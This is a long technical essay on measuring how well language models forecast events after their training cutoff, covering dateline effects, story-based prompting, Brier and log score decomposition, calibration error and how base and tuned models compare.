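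A model's stated year, the one it gives when a prompt asks for it, behaves quite differently. The base versions of two OLMo2 models gave years between 2011 and 2016 on average, although their training text ran to December 2023. They consistently answered 2023 only after instruction tuning.

The two years also respond differently to a change of date. The researchers tuned OLMo2-1B on examples with a system prompt that gave the current year, then changed the year in that prompt to each of 351 values from 1900 to 2250. The stated year matched the new one in 94.6% of cases, but the implicit year matched in only 1.7% and stayed between 2019 and 2030. With 2223 in its prompt, for example, the tuned model gave 2223 as the current year, but the year implied by its grammar was still 2023. Newer models did better, though not reliably. Of nine models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families, Qwen3.5-27B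 did best, matching the implicit year in 53.3% of cases, and the others were all below 40%.

These results leave open whether base models use datelines. The experiments that changed the date used tuned models and put the date in a system prompt, whereas datelines appear in the kind of document that base models learn to continue. The experiments also measured only verb tense. But a system prompt that names the year is about as explicit as a date can be, so the assumption that a dateline works better needs evidence.

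A tester can use a single prompt to check whether a dateline after the training cutoff affects how the model continues an article. For a model whose training text ends in 2025, the prompt would contain a March 2027 dateline followed by "In 2026 there". If "will" is still more likely than "was" as the next word, the model is probably continuing the article as if it were written in 2025. If "was" is more likely, the dateline has at least changed the grammar, although the forecasts could still be poor.

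A model that treats the date as real may still assume outdated facts about the world. Van Adrichem and colleagues had the base versions of OLMo2 complete sentences such as "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of", testing 18 recurring facts with three wordings each. The models gave an answer that was up to date as of the cutoff in 4% of cases, a real but outdated answer in 81%, and an invented one in the rest. A model given an article dated 2027 may therefore rely on facts several years older than its cutoff, which lengthens the information gap. Putting recent facts in the opening paragraphs would help, as long as they predate the forecast date.

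### Other ways to read a future date

No document in the training text honestly carries a date after the cutoff. The documents that do carry one are stories, misprints or predictions, and a model could treat the tester's article as any of these. The probability it gives to a passage is then a mixture:

P(*x* | dateline) = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> P(*h* | dateline) × P(*x* | *h*, dateline)

where *h* runs over the possible readings. Each reading distorts the forecast differently.

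| Reading | What the continuation resembles | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine later report | News from that date | Reporting bias only |
| Fiction | A story that needs a plot | Dramatic events too likely |
| Misprint | News from before the cutoff | Change too unlikely |
| Old prediction | An earlier writer's expectations | The expected outcome too certain |

Suppose a model would give an event a 10% probability if the text were a genuine report, 60% if it were fiction and 0% if it were a misdated old article. If the model weights these possibilities at 50%, 30% and 20%, it gives the event 23% overall, rather than the 10% it would give in a genuine report. Neither summing paraphrases nor correcting for reporting bias would remove this error.

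Hubinger and colleagues' best guess is that models write present-day text under a future date, but they acknowledge that direct evidence is hard to get. They found that GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the real present even when the prompt set a later date. They also asked an earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. However, it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. Because its judgments were so unreliable, they are weak evidence for any theory of how models interpret dates. Both models were also tuned, so base models may behave differently.

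However, training text comes from many dates and doesn't show exactly when the developer stopped collecting it. Developers also often train a finished model further on newer text. A model that has learned these patterns should give some probability to a date after its cutoff being genuine, and more if the date is shortly after the cutoff than if it is decades later.

Changing the training could make the genuine reading more likely. Hubinger and colleagues propose training on text in date order, so that the model always predicts text newer than anything it has seen. They note that each step covers only a short interval, so the model may not learn to predict a year ahead. PIT-4B, one of the models with yearly cutoffs, was trained in date order. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest labelling every training document with its date and web address. A tester could then request a document from a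 reliable newspaper's site on a future date, which would make the model less likely to produce fiction. The labels would need to be accurate throughout training, or the model would learn that some of them are wrong.

### Stories set in the future

Some researchers have used fiction to obtain forecasts. *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) tested ChatGPT in spring 2023 on the 2022 Academy Awards, which took place about six months after its stated cutoff of September 2021. A direct prompt asked which nominee was most likely to win. A *future narrative* prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two assistants ran each prompt 50 times. The table shows how often GPT-4 named the actual winner.

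| Award | Winner | Direct prompt | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting actor | Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Actor | Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting actress | Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Actress | Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Picture | *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

The story improved the results partly because it removed the option of declining to answer. For best actor, GPT-4 declined to answer the direct prompt in almost half the runs and named several people in another quarter. When it chose one actor, it chose Smith 19 times and Denzel Washington 7 times, so Smith's share of the clear answers was 73%.

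These shares are not evidence that continuation sampling is calibrated, although they look like its output. Five awards are too few for a reliability curve, and the models were tuned, not base models. The word "base" in the revised paper's title only means ChatGPT without further training. The prompt also listed the nominees, whom the Academy chose after the cutoff. And a 100% share for Kotsur is surprisingly high for a real forecast from data that predates the usual preliminary awards. GPT-3.5, which has the same stated cutoff, named him in 2 of 100 stories and J. K. Simmons in 83.

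Later information in GPT-4's training could explain the difference. But neither model could name the 2022 college basketball champions or winning lottery numbers, which no forecaster could have predicted. For the revision, *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* (2024), Pham and Cunningham repeated the test in May 2024 with versions whose training covered the awards. GPT-4's accuracy rose significantly, often to 100%, which makes widespread leakage in the first test less likely. The comparison cannot rule out leakage about Kotsur, because GPT-4's accuracy on his award was already 100% in the first test.

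The same project also used stories to elicit monthly inflation figures for the year after the cutoff, and the figures varied with the story. When an unnamed economist lectured to students, they were mostly wrong. When the speaker was Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, the figures changed substantially and were closer to the inflation that consumers expected in surveys than to actual inflation. Mentioning Russia's invasion of Ukraine made Powell's figures lower and less accurate. Future inflation does not depend on which character announces it, so at least some of this variation comes from the story's text rather than the model's forecast.

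A larger test found that asking for a story usually makes forecasts worse. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 tuned models on 334 Metaculus questions from summer 2024, with summaries of earlier news provided. The narrative prompt asked for a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the outcome. The prompt described the two as never wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes wrote scripts in which they regretted a failed prediction.

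| Model | Brier score, direct prompt | Brier score, story |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

Eleven of the 12 models did worse with the story, and Qwen3-235B did slightly better. Ten of the 12 also did worse with the story on another 130 questions, for which Lu had saved the news on the day each question opened. The calibration plots show that most models were overconfident with direct prompts, especially about events to which they gave high probabilities. With the story, two Claude models gave about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time.

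The Academy Awards result may have been a special case. Refusals lowered the direct prompt's performance in 2023, whereas the later models answered it. A presenter also always reads out the winner's name at the ceremony, so a story about it has a natural place to state the outcome. Many Metaculus questions are about whether something will happen before a deadline, and a script in which it doesn't happen would be unusual.

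### The closest tests, and the one still missing

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) provides the best direct evidence on scoring passages. Its benchmark, BrainBench, pairs 200 abstracts published in 2023 with versions in which neuroscientists altered the findings, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases". Each model's answer was the version with the lower perplexity. The models were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. Base models did better than their tuned versions.

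The models' accuracy fell sharply when they saw only the sentences with the results, so they were also using the background and methods. The researchers found no sign of memorised abstracts, and scores were no better for papers from early 2023 than for later ones. But *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), a BrainBench follow-up, reports that models perform equally well on scientific text that runs forward or backward. High accuracy may therefore reflect statistical patterns across an abstract more than anything like reasoning from method to result.

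Luo, Rechardt and colleagues describe the models as calibrated because accuracy rose with the difference in perplexity between the two versions. They ranked these differences but did not convert them into probabilities, so a model could pass this test while giving 99% to choices that were right 70% of the time. *PRobELM* (2024), which uses perplexity to rank scenarios by plausibility, also measures the order of the answers. In both tests, one of the options is always true, which removes the reporting bias that affects news.

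No known study plots a reliability curve for a base model's passage scores or sampled continuations on events after its cutoff. The calibration plots by Soru and Marshall use percentages that a tuned model wrote, and the surprisal scores that Levine and colleagues calculated with talkie cover only events that happened.

OLMo2 would be a good model for the missing experiment, because its training text is public and ends in December 2023, which leaves nearly three years of later events. It could run as follows:

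1. Choose about 1,000 yes-or-no questions from several separate periods since the cutoff, keep the natural share of yes answers, and include both scheduled decisions and unscheduled events.
2. Have people who don't know the outcomes write a neutral dated opening and about 20 paraphrases per outcome for each question.
3. Calculate one probability from a single matched pair, one from all the paraphrases and one from 200 sampled continuations.
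4. Estimate *r* for each type of event on the earliest period, and apply the correction only to later ones.
5. Repeat everything with no date and with a date before the cutoff, and run the verb-tense check on every dateline.
6. Plot a reliability curve for each method, and compare the Brier scores with the base rate and with the percentages that the tuned version of the same model writes.

Scheduled and unscheduled questions need separate calibration curves because comparing the curves can reveal the cause of an error. If reporting bias is the main problem, the curve for scheduled decisions should lie near the diagonal, and the curve for unscheduled events should lie far below it until the tester corrects for the bias. If both curves miss the diagonal and the forecasts barely change when the dateline does, the model is probably not conditioning on the dateline as the text's true date.

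## Scoring the forecasts and reading the reliability curve

Whichever method produces the probabilities, a finished test leaves a list of forecasts and a list of outcomes, each a 1 or a 0. Turning them into a reliability curve takes four steps:

1. Sort the forecasts and divide them into groups with about the same number in each.
2. For each group, calculate the average forecast and the share of events that happened.
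3. Plot the share against the average, and add an interval that shows how far chance could have moved each point.
4. Below the curve, show how many forecasts lie at each probability. If most of them are near 0%, the curve reveals little about forecasts of 70%.

An evaluation should report the Brier score and the log score alongside the reliability curve. The *log score* of a forecast is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better for both scores.

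Take 100 invented forecasts with only three different values:

| Forecast | Events | Happened | Observed frequency | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0.22 |

Two points lie on the diagonal, and the third is 10 percentage points below it. Over all 100 forecasts, the Brier score is 0.172 and the log score is 0.52. Always answering 40%, the base rate, would have scored 0.24 and 0.67.

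### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

Let *w* be a group's share of all forecasts, *p* its forecast and *f* its observed frequency. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split in two steps. By the identity that makes the Brier score strictly proper, the average squared error within a group is

(*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*)

The second step averages this over the groups. If *f̄* is the base rate, the average of *f*(1 − *f*) equals *f̄*(1 − *f̄*) minus the variance of the group frequencies around *f̄*. The Brier score is therefore

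Σ *w*(*p* − *f*)² − Σ *w*(*f* − *f̄*)² + *f̄*(1 − *f̄*)

or miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. *Miscalibration* measures how far the points lie from the diagonal. *Discrimination* measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. *Uncertainty* depends only on the questions, and equals the score of a constant forecast at the base rate. (Many papers call the first part "reliability", although a higher value is worse, and the second "resolution", which has nothing to do with settling a question.)

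In the example, miscalibration is 0.4 × 0.10² = 0.004, discrimination is 0.4 × 0.30² + 0.4 × 0.30² = 0.072, and uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. They combine to 0.004 − 0.072 + 0.24 = 0.172, as before.

A forecaster beats the base rate only if its discrimination exceeds its miscalibration. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats this as the minimum for a useful forecast. Li and colleagues report the three parts of the Brier score for Claude Opus on later Polymarket questions: 0.012 for miscalibration, 0.034 for discrimination and 0.215 for uncertainty. The square root of the miscalibration is 0.11, so the typical gap between forecast and observed frequency was about 11 percentage points. Removing the miscalibration entirely would have improved the Brier score only from 0.193 to 0.181, so the model's main weakness was its limited ability to distinguish likely events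 from unlikely ones.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge biological hypotheses rather than future events. Given one true and one false hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Sol would rate the true one higher about 74% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 about 75%. Yet neither model had a significantly better Brier score than a constant forecast of 50%, because their probabilities were poorly calibrated.

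#### The choice of groups

The split is exact only if all forecasts in a group are identical. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that when a group mixes forecasts of 71% and 79%, the three parts add up to the score the forecasts would get if each were replaced by its group's average. Smaller groups don't solve the problem, because if every forecast has its own group, each observed frequency is 0% or 100%, miscalibration equals the whole Brier score, and discrimination equals uncertainty whatever the forecasts were.

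The curve also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 rainfall forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 groups of equal width, and got three very different curves. Their alternative determines the groups from the data. It puts the forecasts in ascending order, each in its own group, then merges neighbouring groups wherever the one with higher forecasts has the lower observed frequency, until the frequencies never fall from one group to the next.

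Replacing each forecast with the observed event frequency in its group gives a recalibrated score. Miscalibration is the original score minus the recalibrated score, and discrimination is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score. This version of the decomposition is exact for any forecasts and also works for the log score. It still overestimates miscalibration in small samples, because the same outcomes determine both the groups and the score.

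### How far chance can move a point

In the example, 28 of 40 events forecast at 80% happened, which is 70%. If the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, the standard error of that frequency would be

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) ≈ 0.063

or about 6 percentage points. The 10-point gap is only 1.6 standard errors. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see 28 or fewer events happen about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence of overconfidence. On a curve with ten points, each with a 9% chance of such a shortfall, the chance that at least one shows it is about 60%. For a 10-point gap at 80% to reach two standard errors, the group needs 64 events. A 5-point gap needs 256.

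Dimitriadis and colleagues distinguish two ways to draw this uncertainty. *Consistency bands* surround the diagonal and show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve could deviate from it, so they are better for testing whether a model is miscalibrated. *Confidence bands* surround the observed curve and show where the true curve might lie, which makes them better for judging how large the error could be.

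The normal approximation for a confidence interval works badly for small groups of forecasts, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for fewer than a few hundred data points. If none of 15 events forecast at 5% happen, the approximation gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would imply that such events are impossible. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0% to about 20%.

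### When the questions share a cause

These calculations assume independent events. Suppose the 40 events come in eight groups of five, such as five questions about each of eight elections, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5. For groups of *m* events with correlation *ρ*, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here the factor is √3, which raises the standard error from 6 points to 11, making it larger than the gap. If the five outcomes in each group were always the same, there would be only eight independent observations and the standard error would be 14 points.

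In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for a reading test with several questions per passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups (here, passages) next to the number of questions. A model's repeated answers to the same question also form a group, so running 100 questions five times does not produce 500 independent observations.

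The simplest way to get accurate intervals for a whole curve is to resample groups of questions. The tester randomly draws as many groups as the original test had, with replacement, and recalculates the curve and the scores. A group drawn twice counts twice, with all its questions. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Outcomes that share a cause have to be resampled together. Murphy tested BLF on 791 outcomes from 400 questions, some with several deadlines, and resampled whole questions to account for the overlap between deadlines. But all the forecasts date from 26 October or 9 November 2025, so a shock that affected many questions that winter would not widen the intervals. Resampling whole periods would account for such shocks, but two periods are too few. With only two or three, it is better to show a separate reliability curve for each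 period.

Resampling by period can also make an interval narrower. *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (2026) measures how well a model ranked groups of investments in each of 36 months. Treating the months as independent gave an interval of −0.02 to 0.28 for the average monthly correlation, while resampling in blocks of six months gave 0.04 to 0.23. Good months tended to follow bad ones slightly more often than chance would predict. But 36 months contain only six separate blocks, too few to put much trust in the narrower interval, and the paper treats the result cautiously.

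### Expected calibration error

Many papers reduce the curve to one number, the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which is the average distance from the diagonal, with each group weighted by its share of the forecasts:

ECE = Σ *w* |*p* − *f*|

*CHAIN* (2026), which describes a forecasting system, uses this definition with groups of equal width. In the example, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04.

Unlike the Brier score, the ECE is not a proper score, and always answering with the base rate gives a perfect 0. It can also hide large differences between methods. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's stated confidence, the agreement between its repeated answers and a signal from its activations. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell the three apart, but agreement between answers had more than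 twice the discrimination of stated confidence.

The ECE is also too high in small samples. Chance pushes some points above the diagonal and others below it, and because the formula ignores the direction, these deviations add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster's *n* forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100% over *K* groups, the ECE averages about 0.31 × √(*K*/*n*):

| Forecasts | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
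|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.07 on 200 questions. Murphy reports that a fitted correction lowered the ECE of one version of BLF from 0.055 to 0.043 on 791 outcomes. With ten groups and evenly spread, independent forecasts, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.035 on that many outcomes. BLF's forecasts met neither condition, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that much of both figures could be noise.

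*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found in simulations that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. It also found that groups with equal numbers of forecasts give less biased results than groups of equal width. Using fewer groups reduces noise but can hide real errors. If events forecast at 65% happen too often and events forecast at 75% too rarely, a group that contains both can land on the diagonal.

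These errors affect which method people choose to correct a model's probabilities. Roelofs and colleagues used calibration error to choose among three such methods for each of ten image classifiers. They chose the best method for three classifiers when they used the usual measure, and for seven when they used a less biased one.

A tester can simulate how much ECE any set of forecasts would show by chance if it were perfectly calibrated. The tester treats each forecast as the true probability, draws random outcomes from those probabilities and calculates the ECE, then repeats this a thousand times. If the real ECE lies well inside the range of simulated values, the test has found no miscalibration. If the questions are related, the simulated outcomes have to be correlated too, or the range will be too narrow.

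### Confidence in an answer is not the probability of "yes"

A 10% chance that an event will happen is equivalent to 90% confidence in the answer "no", but the two numbers produce different reliability curves. A curve for the probability of "yes" runs from 0% to 100%, while a curve for confidence in a yes-or-no answer starts at 50% and plots how often the chosen answer was right.

Suppose a model leans towards "yes":

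| Probability of "yes" | Events | Happened | Chosen answer | Confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 20 | No | 70% | 80% |
| 70% | 100 | 60 | Yes | 70% | 60% |

On the curve for "yes", both points are 10 percentage points below the diagonal, so the ECE is 0.10. The confidence curve has a single point because the model was 70% confident every time. It was right 140 times out of 200, so that point lies on the diagonal and the ECE is 0. The model was overconfident in "yes" and underconfident in "no", and these errors cancel on the confidence curve.

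For a forecasting test, the curve for "yes" is more informative, because a user who acts on a 70% chance of an event needs to know if such events happen only 60% of the time. The curve also distinguishes a lean towards "yes" from overconfidence. A lean puts the points below the diagonal throughout, while overconfidence puts them below it at high probabilities and above it at low ones. The group of 40 events forecast at 80% could not distinguish the two errors by itself, even with a much larger sample, because both put its point below the diagonal.

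### The conclave, worked through

In the conclave example from Paleka and colleagues, one forecaster gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance. The other gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The three-part split shows where the second forecaster's better score comes from.

| | 1% for everyone | Five front-runners |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error for the winner | 0.9801 | 0.8100 |
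| Squared errors for the others | 0.0099 | 0.0424 |
| Brier score (total divided by 100) | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.0019 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

The second forecaster loses 0.0005 through miscalibration but gains 0.0019 by separating the serious candidates from the rest.

The forecaster may not even be miscalibrated. A conclave elects one person, so the observed frequency among five front-runners can only be 0% or 20%, and a forecast of 10% for each will look wrong either way. Yet if one of the five wins in half of all conclaves, those forecasts are calibrated. The 100 questions all depend on a single election, so it would take many conclaves to show whether the forecaster is calibrated.

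For the same reason, the second forecaster's better Brier score is partly luck. If an outsider had won, the second forecaster would have scored 0.0104, worse than the 0.0099 for giving everyone 1%. If the two results were equally likely, the second forecaster's average score would be 0.0095, still slightly better than 0.0099.

### Comparing scores

#### Different base rates

An average Brier score gives little weight to skill on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who answers every rare-event question perfectly but answers 50% on the rest scores 0.125. A second forecaster knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves the Brier score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster averages about 0.10, the better score, since lower is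 better, but someone preparing for disasters would want the first.

Dividing each score by the score for always forecasting the base rate does not make scores from different question sets comparable. MacKay (2025) concludes in *Who has the best probabilities?* that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events and frequencies. Within one test, separate scores for common and rare events at least show the trade-off between the two.

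Comparing models on the same questions avoids most of this problem. In Murphy's experiments, differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores and differences between methods for under 3%. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes the variation they share. Li and colleagues give separate, overlapping 95% intervals for Claude Opus 4.1 (0.173 to 0.193) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.181 to 0.203). But the paired difference was 0.009, with an interval of 0.001 to 0.017, so the newer model was slightly but significantly worse.

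#### Wrong answers under the log score

The log score is much more sensitive than the Brier score to errors near 0% and 100%. Forecasting 1% when the true chance is 3% adds 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, the same as forecasting 51% when the true chance is 53%. The first error adds 0.013 to the expected log score, about 16 times as much as the second. This makes the log score useful for rare events, but it also exaggerates the effect of wrongly recorded outcomes. If an event forecast at 0.1% is wrongly recorded as having happened, the log score for that question is 6.9, which raises the average over 100 questions by 0.07. The average Brier score rises by only 0.01. If the forecast for that event was exactly 0%, the log score is infinite.

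Errors in the recorded answers therefore reward forecasters who avoid extreme probabilities. Paleka and colleagues calculate the effect for a forecaster who knows every true probability, when those probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, reporting the true probabilities gives an average log score of 0.550, and keeping every forecast between 9% and 91% improves it to 0.545. The gain is small here but larger for question sets with many near-certain outcomes. Testers should set any limit on extreme forecasts in advance, apply it to every model and report how many forecasts it changed.

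#### Why the winner may not be the best forecaster

Paleka and colleagues use the coin described earlier, whose later flips land heads either two thirds or one third of the time depending on a secret first flip, to compare three forecasters on the log score, where lower is better. One honestly says 50% every time, one bets that heads are more likely, and one bets on tails. The honest forecaster averages 0.69 per flip however the first flip landed. The other two average 0.64 when their bet is right and 0.87 when it is wrong, or about 0.75 overall. With enough flips, one of the bettors almost always wins the contest, even though the honest forecaster has the best expected score.

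The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest described deliberately structuring answers to "maximize my probability of winning" rather than the chance that each answer was correct. Nobody has shown that language models use such a strategy, but the winner's curse arises even without one.

A worse forecaster can win by luck even when the questions are independent. MacKay considers events that each have a 50% chance and a forecaster who is always 10 points off. Over 100 questions, this forecaster has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster, who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance falls to 2%. If there are 20 such forecasters and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster over 100 questions is about 97%.

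As a rule of thumb, if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by *δ*, the standard deviation of the difference in their average Brier scores is at most *δ*/√*N* for *N* independent questions. With a typical difference of 10 percentage points and 100 questions, that limit is 0.01, so a lead of less than 0.02 could easily be chance. MacKay won a university tournament on the 2010 World Cup by 0.002 over a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and attributed the win to luck.

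The winning candidate's reported score should come from questions that were not used to select it, preferably from a separate period. The same applies when selecting the best of several prompts.

### What a report should contain

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. For readers to judge a claim about calibration, they also need to know how much evidence there is behind the curve. A report should include:

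- the number of questions, the number of independent groups and forecast dates they come from, and the share that resolved yes
- whether the curve shows the probability of "yes" or confidence in the chosen answer
- a reliability curve with the number of forecasts behind each point, the rule for forming the groups, and intervals from resampling whole events or periods
- the Brier and log scores next to those of a constant forecast at the base rate, with any limit on extreme forecasts
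- miscalibration and discrimination as separate numbers
- for any ECE, the range that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get on the same questions
- how many models, prompts and settings the researchers tried, and the chosen one's score on questions that played no part in the choice
- every forecast, forecast date and outcome in a public file, so that others can regroup the questions and redraw the curve

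## How base models and tuned models compare

The best-known reliability curves for a language model come from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. They show, for the base and tuned models, how often an answer to a multiple-choice exam question was right against the probability the model gave to its letter. The base model's points were close to the diagonal, while the tuned model's were further from it. Many readers concluded that tuning damages calibration in general, including in forecasting.

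It was easy to infer that base models would also be better calibrated than tuned models on forecasts, because the curves look just like those from a forecasting test and because pretraining minimises log loss, a strictly proper score, whereas tuning for human approval does not. Little evidence contradicted this inference, since forecasting tests rarely include base models. When the bots in an early Metaculus tournament stayed closer to 50% than the professionals did, one reader suspected that tuning was the cause and suggested trying a base model such as Llama-3-405B. Metaculus had not yet found an entrant that used one.

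Exam questions already had answers when the model was trained, and those answers may have been in its training data. The exam probabilities also came from a single token, the answer letter, while most forecasting tests score a percentage that the model writes.

### Why pretraining can produce calibration

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the GPT-4 result from answer letters to free-form answers. They asked the model each question 50 times at temperature 1, grouped answers with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 answers to a question about the capital of France mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

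More than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics covered models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered without reasoning were well calibrated, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Many tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Their explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its loss by moving some probability away from its favourite answer whenever its confidence is 70%. If *c* is the confidence and *a* the accuracy, the best such change saves

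*a* ln(*a*/*c*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *c*))

per question. This comes to 0.023 in the example and is zero only when *a* equals *c*. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no change of this type would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy to learn, for which they have only partial theoretical support.

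A change is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will be distributed. A model can plausibly do this for a question about a capital city but not for one that needs a long calculation, so the theory predicts that step-by-step reasoning can break calibration. This happened in the mathematics tests, where base models were calibrated when they answered at once but underconfident when they reasoned first. On school-level problems, their most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, but many runs ended in a different answer. If 30 of 50 runs give the most common answer, the model's measured confidence is 60%, even though that answer is nearly always right.

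The theory also predicts which kinds of tuning are risky. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B:

- the base model
- a version tuned to imitate example answers, which still minimises log loss
- a version tuned further with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones

The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Tuning that rewards models using a proper scoring rule on real outcomes would not necessarily cause this miscalibration.

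The argument's main limitation for forecasting is that it covers only questions like those in the training text. Pretraining never penalises a model for errors about events after its cutoff, so a base model can be well calibrated on facts from its training text and still give poor estimates of how quickly the world changes.

### Letting a base model rate a tuned model's answers

In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) had tuned models answer factual questions, then calculated each answer's average token probability with both the tuned model and its base model. Accuracy is the same in both cases because the answers are the same, so any difference in calibration error comes from the probabilities. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on two question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

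| Tuned model | TriviaQA, own probabilities | TriviaQA, base model's | Natural Questions, own | Natural Questions, base model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

The base model's probabilities were better calibrated than the tuned model's every time, but good calibration on one set of trivia questions did not carry over to the other. On Natural Questions, the base model's probabilities were still off by an average of 23 to 32 percentage points. On free-form questions, a rescaling fitted to answers marked right or wrong had a lower error than the base model in 11 of 12 comparisons, though the base model needs no marked answers.

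Tan and colleagues also report that every kind of tuning used in OLMo2's training worsened calibration on TriviaQA. This fits poorly with the Mistral comparison, in which training the model to imitate examples did less harm than DPO. The two results may not conflict, because one study averages token probabilities, which depend partly on wording, and the other counts answers by meaning.

The method did not work as well for newer models that reason at length. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested it on five Qwen3 models and five question sets. For every model and question set, the base model's probabilities were a worse guide than agreement among the tuned model's repeated answers. The long reasoning may be the reason, but the comparison does not isolate its effect.

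These three studies test whether a model's confidence matches the reliability of what it has learned, which is only part of what a forecast requires. None of their questions is about an event after a training cutoff.

### Matched pairs on later events

The most direct evidence would come from a base model and its tuned version forecasting the same events after the training cutoff. Yuan and colleagues tested two such pairs on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They gave the models no access to news and measured confidence from token probabilities.

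| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Reported "Brier score" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, base | 188 | 21% | 0.82 |
| OLMo-7B, tuned | 188 | 65% | 0.38 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base | 145 | 51% | 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B, tuned | 145 | 59% | 0.41 |

The tuned version did better in both pairs, the reverse of what the GPT-4 curves might suggest. However, the gap in the first pair probably has little to do with forecasting. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the base model's 21% accuracy more likely reflects failures to answer in the structured format the prompt required. Yuan and colleagues warn that the gains may not be statistically robust.

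The score also says little about calibration. According to the paper, it compares the model's confidence with a target based on the crowd's last forecast, not with the outcome. If the crowd gave the correct outcome a probability *P*, the target is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(1 + log₂ *P*)</sup>)

Even if the crowd was certain and right, this target is only 73%, so an equally certain model would be penalised. But the published numbers don't seem to follow the formula. OLMo-7B could score 0.82 only if the crowd had typically given the correct outcome about a 10% chance just before the question resolved. The scores are instead close to each model's share of wrong answers, as ordinary Brier scores would be for a model that was almost certain every time. If they are ordinary Brier scores, both versions were severely overconfident, but only a reliability curve could confirm this, and the paper does not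 include one.

### Frontier models without search

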